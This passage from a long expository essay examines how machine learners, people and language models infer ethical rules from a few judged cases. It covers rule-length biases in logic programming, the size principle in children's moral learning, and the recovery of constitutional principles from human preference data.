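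They conclude that a preference for short rules is a bias like any other, which helps when it suits the domain. The older work on decision trees that they review suggests the same. Murphy and Pazzani found in 1993 that slightly larger trees often predict better than the smallest tree that fits the data. In 2011 Zahálka and Železný attributed overfitting to the number of hypotheses a learner tests, not their complexity, which agrees with Shalizi's reading of the theorem.

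Whether ethical judgments are more like Zendo or the drug data is an open question, and the answer may differ between systems. A company's code resembles Zendo because someone wrote the rule first and the judged answers follow from it. If Ross was right that people weigh several duties afresh in each situation, judgments about a patient's refusal may be closer to the drug data.

The small effect may also not carry over to ethics, because a typical task in these domains has far more examples than any of the ethical learners had. The game-rule tasks average 2,745 positive and 375,995 negative examples. The puzzles of the ARC collection, in which a program infers how to transform an image, average 157 positive and 4,846 negative. With so many examples, any two rule sets that fit will usually agree on most new ones too, so the choice between them hardly affects accuracy. Rule sets that fit only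 four or six verdicts can differ much more on new cases.

Accuracy is also an average over test examples that resemble the training examples. If a rule set fails only in a rare kind of case, such as the driver who swerves to avoid a person, the failure would have almost no effect on its accuracy.

### Fewer than ten positive examples

Hocquette and Cropper also sorted their results by the number of positive examples. With fewer than ten, the range in which MedEthEx and GenEth operate, minimising errors and then rule size did beat minimising errors alone. However, only two domains, spreadsheet edits and a satellite's battery faults, average fewer than ten positives. The spreadsheet edits make up 328 of the tasks, and short rules did well on them partly because of recursion, which has no obvious counterpart in a rule about disclosure.

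Description length did worst with few positives because an empty rule set can then have the lowest description length, as with the care robot's three cases. In one domain, about the members of a university department, the rule set with the fewest errors covered 5 of 64 positives, wrongly covered 2 negatives and had 5 literals. Counting the 59 positives it missed, its description length is $59 + 2 + 5 = 66$, while that of an empty rule set is 64 (own arithmetic). The learner therefore returned nothing, as it did for the satellite.

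The same would have happened to MedEthEx. The published principle has 12 literals, counting a head for each of its four clauses, and makes no errors, so its description length is 12. An empty rule set misses the four positive examples, so its description length is 4, and every other rule set in MedEthEx's language has a longer one (own arithmetic). A learner that minimised description length would therefore have chosen the empty set and ranked neither action above the other in any situation. The published principle could not have had a shorter description length than the empty set until the team had judged at least 13 cases.

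With more than 100 positives, the order reversed and description length became the most accurate of the seven. But in the journal version of July 2026, it ranks last on *balanced* accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. This measure stops a learner from scoring well by always answering "no" when most examples are negative. The Hocquette and Cropper preprint of March 2025 had ranked description length among the best three, although the plain accuracies are the same in both versions.

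With fewer than 100 positive examples, the two most accurate cost functions were those that gave priority to avoiding missed positives. They produce very general rules, which cover nearly everything they should and a good deal that they shouldn't. As with the care robot's most general rule sets, whether the learner permits or forbids too much depends on the word the rules define. Hocquette and Cropper's accuracy figure counts these two errors equally.

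### Counting the cases a rule would allow

Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, try to repair the weakness with few examples. Their method also adds the length of the rules to the length of the cases given the rules, but it measures both in bits, as a message from a sender to a receiver. Something with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total is

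$$C(h, E) = -\log_2 P(h) - \log_2 P(E \mid h).$$

This differs from the description length that Popper minimises in two ways. Conditions that hold often take fewer bits to state than conditions that hold rarely, which favours general rules. But the sender must also specify which of the situations covered by the rule came up, and this takes more bits the more situations the rule covers.

The care robot example shows how the two conflict. Suppose the judge has permitted two requests, both from doctors with the patient's consent, one by day and one at night, and has forbidden nothing so far. By description length, the best rule is "always permitted", which has one literal and makes no errors. The table applies the formulas of Sharma and colleagues to three candidates, with all eight possible situations in the background knowledge. It omits the parts of the message that are the same for all three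 (own arithmetic).

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for picking out the cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| always permitted | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| permitted if consent | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| permitted if doctor and consent | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

The longest of the three rules has the shortest message, but this result is quite sensitive to the number of cases. After the first permitted case alone, "always permitted" has the shortest message at 3.0 bits, and the next best rule needs 3.6.

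The method treats the absence of neighbours from the permitted cases as evidence against permitting neighbours. This makes sense if someone drew the cases evenly from everything that is permissible. But if the engineers recorded only requests from doctors, neighbours would be absent whether or not permitting them was right.

Sharma and colleagues compared their measure, minimum message length, with description length on tasks from four sources: drug data, Zendo, one-dimensional ARC puzzles and Michalski's trains. They found no significant difference on the 30 standard tasks, or when they added random errors to the examples. Minimum message length did better when training sets were small or unbalanced. It was ahead at all eight sizes from 1 to 500 examples, with the largest gain, 6.8 points, for a single example. In a separate experiment, it gained 9.2 points when all the examples were positive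 and 25.9 points when all were negative.

Some of these gains come from comparison with a weak baseline. With only positive examples, minimizing description length selects a rule that classifies everything as positive, which scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Most of the experiments also chose the best of 10,000 randomly generated programs per task instead of searching for the optimum, and the faster version of the method only approximates the message length. Still, of the measures that researchers have compared with description length, this one is aimed most directly at training sets as small as those in machine ethics, though nobody appears to have tried it there.

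It also needs information that an ethicist may not have. Counting the situations a rule covers requires a list of all the possible situations. There are 18 for a refused treatment, but MedEthEx's vocabulary allows 729 triples of differentials, and the message length depends on which list the designer uses.

### Letting several rule sets vote

A learner can also combine several rule sets instead of choosing one. In *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles*, Mingyue Liu and Andrew Cropper run Popper once and save every rule set at least as good as the best one found so far. The saved rule sets then vote on new examples. The weight of each vote rises with the share of training examples the rule set classifies correctly and falls with the rule set's description length.

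The experiment covered 37 tasks with three cost functions each, 111 combinations in all. Voting improved accuracy in 45 of them and reduced it in 3. The average gain was 0.2 points when Popper minimised errors and then size, 0.5 points when it minimised description length, and 11.8 points when it minimised missed positives first. The last gain is large because that cost function overfits badly, and voting recovers most of the lost accuracy.

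A smaller experiment in the study is more relevant to rival rule sets. Liu and Cropper compared a pool containing one optimal rule set with a pool containing several equally good ones. The additional rule sets improved accuracy in 7 of the 111 combinations, and the average change was 0.03 points. As with the size criterion, a likely reason for the small effect is that the tied rule sets agreed on nearly all the test examples.

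The weights that worked best on the validation data penalize length only slightly. A rule set ten literals longer than another with the same errors keeps 98% of the other's weight (own arithmetic). So the procedure gives long and short rules almost equal votes, at least when they differ in length by no more than the rivals in the ethical examples do.

If the care robot's three one-condition rules voted after the first two judged cases, they would have equal weights, and the robot would tell whenever at least two of the three features were present. It would disclose a patient's medication without consent to a doctor who comes by day, because the "doctor" and "daytime" rules would outvote the "consent" rule. Nobody proposed this two-out-of-three rule, and a nurse who wanted to object to it would first have to work it out from the separate rules. Voting is still useful because the vote is split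 in all six unjudged situations, and a robot that reported the split could ask a person to decide.

### When the user sets the cost

The cost functions discussed so far are general-purpose, but users of FastLAS can write their own. Law, Russo and colleagues published FastLAS in 2020 and applied it to tasks including access control, where a system learns from past decisions who may open which files. They argued that a preference for short rules suits access control poorly, because with little data it produces very general rules, and a security policy should be tight.

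An invented example shows the problem. A hospital records four yes/no features of each request to open a patient's file: whether the person is clinical staff, works on the patient's ward, is on shift, and uses a hospital computer. The log contains three kinds of request, all from clinical staff on shift. The system granted access to staff from the patient's ward, whether or not they used a hospital computer. It refused a staff member from another ward who used a hospital computer.

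"Grant if same ward" is the only one-condition rule that fits the log. It grants eight of the 16 possible kinds of request, but only two of those eight appear in the log. The other six include the ward's receptionist reading the file from home on a day off. The rule "grant if clinical staff and same ward and on shift" also fits, and it grants only the two kinds in the log.

Suppose the hospital scores a rule by its number of literals plus a price $\lambda$ for each kind of request it grants. The best rule then depends on the price (own arithmetic):

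| Rule | Literals | Kinds granted | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| same ward | 2 | 8 | $\lambda$ is below 0.25 |
| same ward and one of "clinical staff" or "on shift" | 3 | 4 | $\lambda$ is between 0.25 and 0.5 |
| same ward, clinical staff and on shift | 4 | 2 | $\lambda$ is above 0.5 |

In the middle range, two rules tie, so a custom penalty doesn't always give a unique answer either. A high penalty also causes harm, because it selects the third rule, which locks out a doctor whom the ward calls in from home in an emergency before her shift begins.

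The custom cost does make the choice explicit. With the default preference for short rules, the hospital accepts the six unsupported kinds of access without anyone having considered them, whereas to set $\lambda$ someone has to ask how bad an unsupported grant is. The judged cases don't determine the answer, just as they don't determine the separate weights for the two kinds of error.

### When the judge may be wrong in unknown ways

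The methods above treat a verdict as correct, or as correct apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer trying to infer a person's values from their behaviour without knowing how rational the person is. They split behaviour into a set of preferences and a planner, which turns preferences into actions. Many such pairs fit any given behaviour. The person may be perfectly rational and want exactly what they did, perfectly irrational and want the opposite, or have no preferences and just act that way. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour, so a preference for simplicity does not exclude them. They also argue that the pair most people would find reasonable is likely to be more complex. Observing more behaviour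 doesn't help, because all these pairs would still fit it, so the observer has to add an assumption about which actions are mistakes. A learner of ethical rules faces the same problem if it has to find what the judge would have said without fatigue, prejudice or haste, rather than only reproduce the judge's verdicts. For instance, a judge who refuses disclosure to neighbours may be protecting patients or may just distrust neighbours, and the shortest rule that fits the refusals is the same in both cases.

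## How people infer moral rules from a few examples

Children also infer rules from other people's verdicts, and they often don't settle on the shortest rule that fits. A child whose parents scold her whenever she breaks a promise concludes that she must not break her promises. The same scoldings fit a broader rule, that there should be no broken promises, which would also require her to stop her brother from breaking his. The two rules differ on whether she did wrong if she could have stopped someone else from breaking a promise and didn't.

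An *act-based* rule forbids only producing an outcome, while a *consequence-based* rule also forbids allowing it. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his co-authors argue that people use sound statistical reasoning to infer act-based rules from a few examples.

### The argument from scant evidence

Their opponents compare morality with grammar. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky hold that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar they end up knowing, so part of it must be innate. John Mikhail and others make the same argument about morality. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, describes one of their main pieces of evidence. Most people judge that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. These judgments match the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing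 harm as a means is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. Hardly any parent teaches this doctrine. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an analysis of recorded conversations suggesting that parents rarely state moral rules to young children and, when they do, mostly say "no" or "don't".

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar et al., 2016) argues that a principle from research on word learning can explain such distinctions without an innate moral grammar. In the standard example, three- and four-year-olds who hear a new word for one Dalmatian apply it to dogs in general, but if they hear it for three Dalmatians, they apply it only to Dalmatians. Both meanings fit all three examples, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence that every dog the speaker pointed to was a Dalmatian.

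### The size principle

The philosopher Joshua May (2023), in his *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the reasoning with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one, rolls it 12 times and never gets a number above 5. Any of the dice could produce these rolls. But each number has a probability of 1/6 on the six-sided die and 1/10 on the ten-sided one, so the series is about 460 times as probable on the six-sided die (own arithmetic).

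To apply this to rules, treat each rule as the set of violations it covers, and assume that a teacher picks examples at random from that set. If a rule $h$ covers $size(h)$ kinds of violation, each kind has a probability of $1/size(h)$ of being the next example. For $n$ examples, we multiply this probability by itself $n$ times. Bayes' rule then combines the result with the prior $P(h)$, which is how plausible the learner found the rule before hearing any examples:

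$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(h) \times \left(\frac{1}{size(h)}\right)^n$$

Here $D$ stands for the examples, and the formula applies to rules that cover all of them. A rule that misses any of them has a probability of zero.

Suppose a child is learning her family's rule about mud in the kitchen. The narrow rule, "don't bring mud in," forbids two acts, carrying mud in on her shoes and carrying it in on her clothes. The broad rule, "no mud in the kitchen," also forbids six ways of allowing mud in the kitchen, such as holding the door open for a muddy dog or not wiping up after her brother. She hears three scoldings, all for bringing mud in. If each scolding is equally likely to be for any act the rule forbids, the probability of these three is $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$ under the narrow rule and $(1/8)^3 = 1/512$ under the broad one, a ratio of 64 to 1.

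The broad rule is simpler, so suppose the child began by thinking it ten times as plausible as the narrow one.

| Scoldings, all for bringing mud in | Ratio of probabilities, narrow to broad | Odds after including the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 for the broad rule |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 for the broad rule |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 for the narrow rule |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 for the narrow rule |
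| 4 | 256 to 1 | 25.6 to 1 for the narrow rule |

Two scoldings are enough to overturn the prior, and a third makes the narrow rule about 86% probable. But a single scolding for letting the dog in would reverse this, however many came before it, because the narrow rule doesn't cover that case. She could keep the narrow rule only if she suspected her parents of a mistake.

A Bayesian learner can weigh several possible rules instead of choosing one. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) applies the size principle to a game in which people see a few numbers and guess which others belong with them. Its model averages the predictions of all the candidate concepts, weighting each by its probability. After three scoldings, a child who reasoned this way would think it about 14% likely that letting the dog in breaks the rule (own arithmetic), which might be enough to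 make her ask.

### A learner that counts only conditions

Of the hospital's two possible rules for opening patients' files, "same ward" covers eight kinds of request, and the longer rule, with three conditions, covers two. If the granted requests fit both rules, a learner that minimises the number of conditions chooses "same ward" whether it has seen three granted requests or three hundred. The size principle favours the rule that covers fewer kinds of request, so the longer rule soon becomes more probable, even from a prior of 10 to 1 against it.

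Bayes' rule alone doesn't produce this difference. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a Bayesian learner called the "Rational Rules model", unrelated to Nichols's book of the same name. The researchers drew a million rules about three yes/no features from a grammar that produces short rules more often, so short rules have a higher prior. Each judged case then multiplies a rule's probability by one number if the rule gives the right verdict and by a much smaller one if it doesn't. In one of their two settings, these numbers are about 0.94 and 0.06 (own arithmetic).

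The number of situations a rule covers plays no part in this, so two rules that fit every case keep the odds they started with. The broad rule about mud would stay ahead by 10 to 1 however many such cases the learner saw. The message length of Sharma and colleagues is the closest to the size principle among the measures ILP researchers use, because it also penalizes a rule for everything it covers.

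### One violation, then three rules

In the 2016 experiments, participants learned a new rule from examples of people breaking it. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, the examples had the form "X did A, which caused C". Participants extended the rule to other actions with similar outcomes, but not to people who had failed to prevent the outcome, unless the training examples included such a failure.

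Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. The size principle doesn't fully explain this. In the kitchen, one example multiplies the odds of the narrow rule by only 4, so a child who began at 10 to 1 in favour of the broad rule would still favour it. People who reach the narrow rule after one example probably already favoured act-based rules, or at least had no strong preference for broad ones.

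Ayars and Nichols considered whether the preference for act-based rules is innate or learned from the rules people meet, most of which are act-based. They call the learned version an *overhypothesis*, a term from the book in which Goodman set out his riddle about green and grue. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles, each all one colour, and then draws a blue marble from a new bag will expect the rest to be blue. Similarly, someone who has learned many act-based rules can take a new rule to be act-based after one example.

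Three studies tested whether the rules people have learned affect how they interpret a new one. In the first, participants learned either three consequence-based rules or three act-based rules, and then a new rule. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule prohibited allowing the outcome as well as causing it. In the second, learning three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In the third, participants who saw strict-liability laws, which punish people even for accidents, were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

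Three rules were enough to shift people towards a broad reading of a fourth. That is surprisingly few if participants were adding them to all the act-based rules they had learned in their lives, because three exceptions should then make little difference. They may instead have treated the rules in the experiment as a separate system, as a traveller might treat the rules of a new country. That would be a sensible way to reason, but it would make the studies better evidence of how people learn what kind of rules a new system contains than of where their original preference came from.

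### Hibbles and Glerks

Partington and colleagues applied the size principle to a different question, whether a rule binds everyone or only one group. They told 480 adults, recruited online, about an island inhabited by Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers from one group, with the words "This is against the rule". Participants judged whether other individuals were breaking the rule too.

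The researchers varied the size of the highlighted group, which made up 20%, 50%, 80% or all of the islanders. If the rule binds everyone, it would be a striking coincidence for four violators to come from a group that makes up 20% of the island, but not from one that makes up 80%. The table shows how often people applied the rule to a ribbon-wearer from a group that had supplied no violators. The model's figures come from the formula above, with equal priors for the two rules.

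| Highlighted group's share of the island | Model | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

The adults' answers moved in the direction the model predicts, but the adults applied the rule to outsiders far more often than it predicts. Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason as the formula describes, starting from a prior that favours rules applying to everyone.

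However, no single prior fits the adults' answers. Matching the 28% takes a prior of about 240 to 1 in favour of the rule for everyone, while matching the 48% takes only about 2 to 1 (own arithmetic). Between the 20% and 80% conditions, the answers shifted about as much as the formula predicts for 0.6 of an example, although the participants had seen four. Careless answers may be part of the explanation, since they would flatten the differences. The participants may also have assumed that whoever made the video chose a group first and then picked four of its members. In that case, the four examples amount to a single draw, and a modest shift is the right response.

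The second study tested 120 children aged five to eight, who saw only the 20% and 80% versions. The seven- and eight-year-olds behaved somewhat like the adults. In the trials that the researchers could score, they restricted the rule to the highlighted group 33% of the time when that group was a minority and 18% of the time when it was a majority. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both versions. When the researchers asked children to state the rule in their own words, even the younger ones showed some sensitivity to group size.

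This study follows up on the earlier experiments but does not repeat them, since it leaves out the difference between doing and allowing. Partington and colleagues also note that their rules were about ribbons and hats, and that people may have different priors about moral rules. Their earlier meta-analysis, from 2021, covered 1,369 children aged four to thirteen and found that their learning of new norms was sensitive to the evidence.

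### Which rules the learner considers

The size principle needs a list of candidate rules, and it gives poor results if the list is too long. Partington and colleagues quote Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum on this problem in word learning. If every logically possible meaning has the same prior, the best one covers only the examples the learner has seen, and the learner never generalises. With equal priors, the care robot would end up with the rule Golem gave it after one permitted case.

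The size principle therefore limits the effect of a preference for simple or broad rules but does not eliminate it. In the island study, the model included only two candidate rules, one for a single group and one for everyone, but the children thought of others. Of their 198 answers that stated a recognisable rule, ten restricted it to certain members of the group, and four said that one group may not wear the item while the other must.

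The size of a rule also depends on how the learner divides up the world, just as its length depends on the vocabulary. If the child with the muddy kitchen treats all six ways of allowing mud as one kind of violation, the broad rule covers three kinds and the narrow one still covers two. The same three scoldings then favour the narrow rule by only 3.4 to 1, so the 10 to 1 prior for the broad rule keeps it ahead (own arithmetic).

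Nativists can object further that a learner who compares "producing" with "allowing" must already have both concepts, along with that of an agent. Lopez accepts that children probably have some innate social and normative capacities, but she thinks these aren't specific to morality. Nichols, in *Rational Rules* (2021), likewise claims only that the learning procedures are general-purpose. This reply works quite well for doing and allowing, where a narrow rule covers some of the cases that a broad one covers. The narrow and broad candidates are harder to identify for a rule against unreasonable risks, one of Mikhail's examples, because applying it means weighing the chance of harm against the burden of avoiding it.

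The number of possible rules may also affect how people learn from outcomes. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* reports four experiments in which people saw how their choices in moral dilemmas turned out. Participants learned less when following moral rules led to good outcomes than when weighing costs and benefits did. One explanation the researchers suggest is that there is a single cost-benefit strategy but a vast number of rules, and the relevant rule differed across the 13 dilemmas.

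### Whether adults pick examples at random

Lopez, answering a reader's question, says that the learner expects the examples to be "random and representative", but parents don't scold at random. If parents mostly notice what their children do and seldom what the children fail to prevent, a child will hear few complaints about omissions even when the parents mind them just as much.

Suppose that under the broad rule, nine out of ten scoldings would be for bringing mud in, because parents mostly see those offences. Three such scoldings then favour the narrow rule by only 1.4 to 1, and the broad rule is still more likely, by about 7 to 1 (own arithmetic). A child who wrongly assumed the examples were random would become confident in the narrow rule without good reason. Engineers who recorded only doctors' requests would mislead the care robot in the same way.

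May reports that ordinary experience and recorded conversations suggest children often hear only about what they themselves should or shouldn't do. This supports Nichols's premise about the evidence but doesn't show why adults talk that way. May also points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can reply that people learn these broad rules when someone complains about an omission, and by the formula one clear complaint is enough. But then children must hear such complaints fairly often, and the more often they do, the weaker the claim that nearly all their evidence concerns actions.

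Teachers may also choose examples to help the learner. In *Rational Rules*, Nichols argues that people can learn a "principle of liberty", which permits anything not expressly prohibited. Mikhail thinks a principle of this kind is innate. On Nichols's account, as May describes it, learners can infer it from what teachers choose to mention. If a teacher who knows the rules tells a pupil what is forbidden, the pupil can reasonably assume that everything else is allowed. The customer-service chatbot made the same assumption, but its six judged answers can hardly have covered everything the company forbids, so it lacked the pupil's justification.

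### Whether an innate bias is still needed

The studies by Ayars and Nichols show that experience can change what people expect of a new rule. This fits a learned bias, but it also fits an innate bias that experience can adjust, and Ayars and Nichols claim only that the bias "might be acquired". The participants had already learned hundreds of rules, so the studies cannot show what they expected before they had learned any.

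The island study included younger learners, and its results fit neither side's account well. People who think humans have an innate tribal bias would expect children to restrict a rule to the group that broke it, but the youngest children did this least. The statistical account predicts that verdicts will vary with the size of the group, but the youngest children's verdicts did not. Partington and colleagues suggest that the preference for rules that bind everyone could be an overhypothesis about social norms, and leave its origin open.

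May asks whether it matters much if act-based rules are learned or innate, since both sides can explain them by their usefulness. Nichols thinks these rules are easier to follow and enforce, and a nativist can say that evolution favoured them for the same reason. Nichols replies that learned rules can change when the evidence changes, so people are not stuck with a fixed moral grammar.

### Learning a rule and asking what it is for

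Nichols argues that the learner's inference is rational, but a rational inference can still produce a bad rule. The learner's evidence is mainly what parents or society treat as violations, and May notes that this "isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics".

*Learning social rules* makes the more basic objection that moral rules should come from reflection on what a rule is for. It accepts that the participants' caution about omissions is sensible for arbitrary rules, and even for laws, but not for moral rules. People who ask what purpose is served by a law that lets only men vote have trouble finding one that applies to men and not to women, and the law looks as arbitrary as one based on odd and even birthdays. A child who asks why her parents object to mud will probably work out that they want a clean floor, and that she should shut the door to keep the dog out, without hearing anyone scolded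 for leaving it open.

May gives a historical example of people revising a rule in a similar way. American attitudes to gay people changed quickly over a few decades, across age groups and religious denominations, so teaching the young differently explains little of the change. He thinks a larger factor was that people learned that a daughter, friend or colleague they already loved and respected was gay, and could not reconcile condemning other gay relationships with accepting that person's.

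## Language models asked to state the rule behind a set of judgments

The programs described so far built their rules from features that people had listed for them. MedEthEx's rules, for instance, could not mention an agreement the patient had made beforehand. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, doesn't need such a list. When someone describes a case and a verdict in English and asks for the reason, it can cite any feature that English has words for.

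Researchers have asked language models to state the rule behind people's judgments of chatbot answers. Developers use these judgments to train and compare their models. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, usually without giving a reason. Many of these choices are about style and have little to do with ethics, but the model still has to infer a rule from judged cases.

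### Inverse Constitutional AI

In *constitutional AI*, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges answers by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and look for the list. They want the constitution $c$ that solves

$$\max_c \ \text{agreement}(p_o, p_M(c)) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \leq n,$$

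where $p_o$ stands for people's original choices, $p_M(c)$ for the choices that a model $M$ makes when it follows $c$, and $|c|$ for the number of principles. Simplicity comes in only as a cap on that number, which is five in most of the experiments. The method has five steps.

1. A language model looks at one judged pair at a time and proposes principles that might explain the choice, each in ten words or fewer.
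2. A second program groups the principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. The method picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies every remaining principle to every pair and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant".
5. The method drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, or that are relevant to less than a tenth of the pairs. It ranks the others by right answers minus wrong ones, much as Aleph does by default, and keeps the best.

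A model then judges the pairs again, using the final list.

For the first step, Findeis and colleagues use two prompts, because a single one gave too little variety. One prompt tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad answers, which affects the model's vocabulary. The best list from one dataset contains both "includes redundant information" and "provides detailed information and context", which may well describe the same long answers, first critically and then favorably.

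### How well the principles reproduce the judgments

Findeis and colleagues wrote three small datasets, each with 30 pairs and based on three known rules. The first follows arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The second prefers truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reverses the second's verdicts. They also used AlpacaEval, in which four people judged each of 648 pairs, and a reversed version of it. On AlpacaEval they learned each list from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. On the small datasets they tested on the training pairs.

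| Judgments | Model that judges again | Agreement without principles | Agreement with learned principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| arbitrary tastes | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| the same, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% |

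The first and third rows are good evidence that the principles carry information, since nothing else the model was given indicated that the judge liked cats or wanted false answers. The second and fourth rows don't support this, because the model agreed with people more often when it was given no principles.

The candidates need to be tested against the judged cases. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the last two steps and chose principles at random, GPT-4o's agreement on reversed AlpacaEval fell from 66% to 41%. The model's first guesses at people's reasons were often bad rules. The same is true of the first guesses in logic-based systems, which generate many candidates and discard most of them.

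Some accidental correlates pass the test. In one run on the reversed small dataset, the list that reproduced all 30 verdicts included the principle "provides incorrect details about the US capital". The rule behind the data was to prefer false answers, and at least one pair presumably concerned the capital. The correlate does little harm here because the list also contains a principle favouring inaccurate information in general.

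### Different lists with the same score

Findeis and colleagues say that a list of principles that performs well is rarely the only one. They call this the Rashomon effect, a name the statistician Leo Breiman used in 2001 for when very different models fit the same data equally well. A principle can therefore reproduce the annotators' choices without being their reason. On AlpacaEval, three of the six runs produced principles favouring wordy or redundant answers, which the annotators probably never intended to reward.

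They argue that such a principle is still worth knowing about, because a model trained on the same data might adopt it. But they warn against reading a list as an account of people's minds. For people born in one region, they learned lists from 30 judgments. These lists tended to favor concise answers and raised agreement on those same judgments from 58% to 77%. Several explanations could fit so little data, and someone could choose the one that supports a prejudice.

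Rival rules are easiest to see in the case of one user of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. Findeis and colleagues ran the method six times on this user's judgments of 12 pairs, producing a list of three principles each time. One list reproduced all 12 judgments, and the other five reproduced 11 each (own arithmetic). Under the list that reproduced all 12, better answers avoid anachronisms, avoid unrelated remarks about how people perceive exercise, and explain the word "plagiarism". Under one of the others, better answers give a detailed and clear explanation, a clear account of a joke's wordplay, and the right timeline for the Beatles. These two lists have nothing in common unless the anachronism was about the Beatles.

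Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) give an example with more data in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They ran the method with two models on 800 judged pairs from PRISM, a collection of conversations, many about values and controversial topics. DeepSeek v3.1 produced principles about understanding the user's concern, paying attention to relationships and staying in character. GPT-4o-mini produced principles about inviting the user to say more, giving advice on cash flow and describing cleaning steps in detail. When each model applied its own principles to 400 new pairs, DeepSeek v3.1 matched people's choices 65.7% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues chose these two runs because the scores were so close, so the example doesn't show how often different principles score this closely.

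Equal scores also give very little information about how often the two lists agree. The models would agree on nearly all 400 pairs if they made mistakes on the same ones, but on only 32% if they never made a mistake on the same pair (own arithmetic). Nobody seems to have published the actual figure for these lists, or for any other two that a language model derived from the same judgments.

The closest measurements keep the list of principles fixed and change how a model applies it. Clifford and colleagues compared two methods across 18 combinations of model and dataset. In one, a model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, it applied each principle separately and took the majority answer. The two methods agreed on 73% of new pairs. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time, compared with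 about 80% when the same model read the principle twice. Two lists with different contents would probably agree no more often than two readings of the same list.

Other recent work adds more candidates. *Democratic ICAI*, a 2026 workshop paper, has several invented personas debate each judged pair to collect competing reasons for the same choice. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares principles from Inverse Constitutional AI with those from a method that aims to ground principles in people's reasons and values. When people rated the 20 principles one at a time, the two sources did not differ significantly on six of seven measures, or in which principles people preferred. This casts doubt on whether people can choose between rival lists by reading them. Each principle may look acceptable on its own, but the reader still won't know which cases the lists disagree on.

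### Do language models choose the simplest rule?

An ILP system returns a short rule set because its designers programmed it to. A language model has no such programmed preference among rules, so researchers have to find out by experiment which kinds of rules it tends to state.

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) introduces more than 2,000 puzzles. Each describes an invented world in which kinds of creature form a tree. The names are made up, so a model can't rely on what it already knows. Sun and Saparov remove some facts from the description and add observations that those facts would explain, and the model has to supply the missing facts.

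In one puzzle, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The intended answer is that dalpists are rainy. A rival answer is that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. Both explain all three observations, but only the intended answer implies that gergits are rainy.

Sun and Saparov score an answer in three ways. *Weak accuracy* asks whether it explains every observation, and *strong accuracy* whether it is exactly the simplest explanation. The third score, *quality*, measures how much each statement explains:

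$$q(H) = \frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} n(h)}{\frac{1}{|H^*|}\sum_{h^* \in H^*} n(h^*)}$$

Here $H$ is the model's answer, $H^*$ is the simplest answer, and $n(h)$ is the number of times the statement $h$ helps explain an observation. An answer that leaves an observation unexplained scores 0. In the rainy puzzle, the intended statement explains three observations, while each of the rival's three statements explains one. The rival is therefore weakly correct, with a quality of 1/3 by my arithmetic.

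They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, o3 and, in a later version of the paper, GPT-5.4. When one fact was missing and the tree had a single level, all the models scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. With several missing facts, accuracy on the basic test fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o when the tree went from one level to two, although the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, the models explained all the observations at least 20% of the time but hardly ever found the simplest explanation.

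GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. On small trees they often came close to perfect weak accuracy. Their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew, so even these models often returned an explanation that fitted the observations but was longer than necessary. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may have narrowed the gap.

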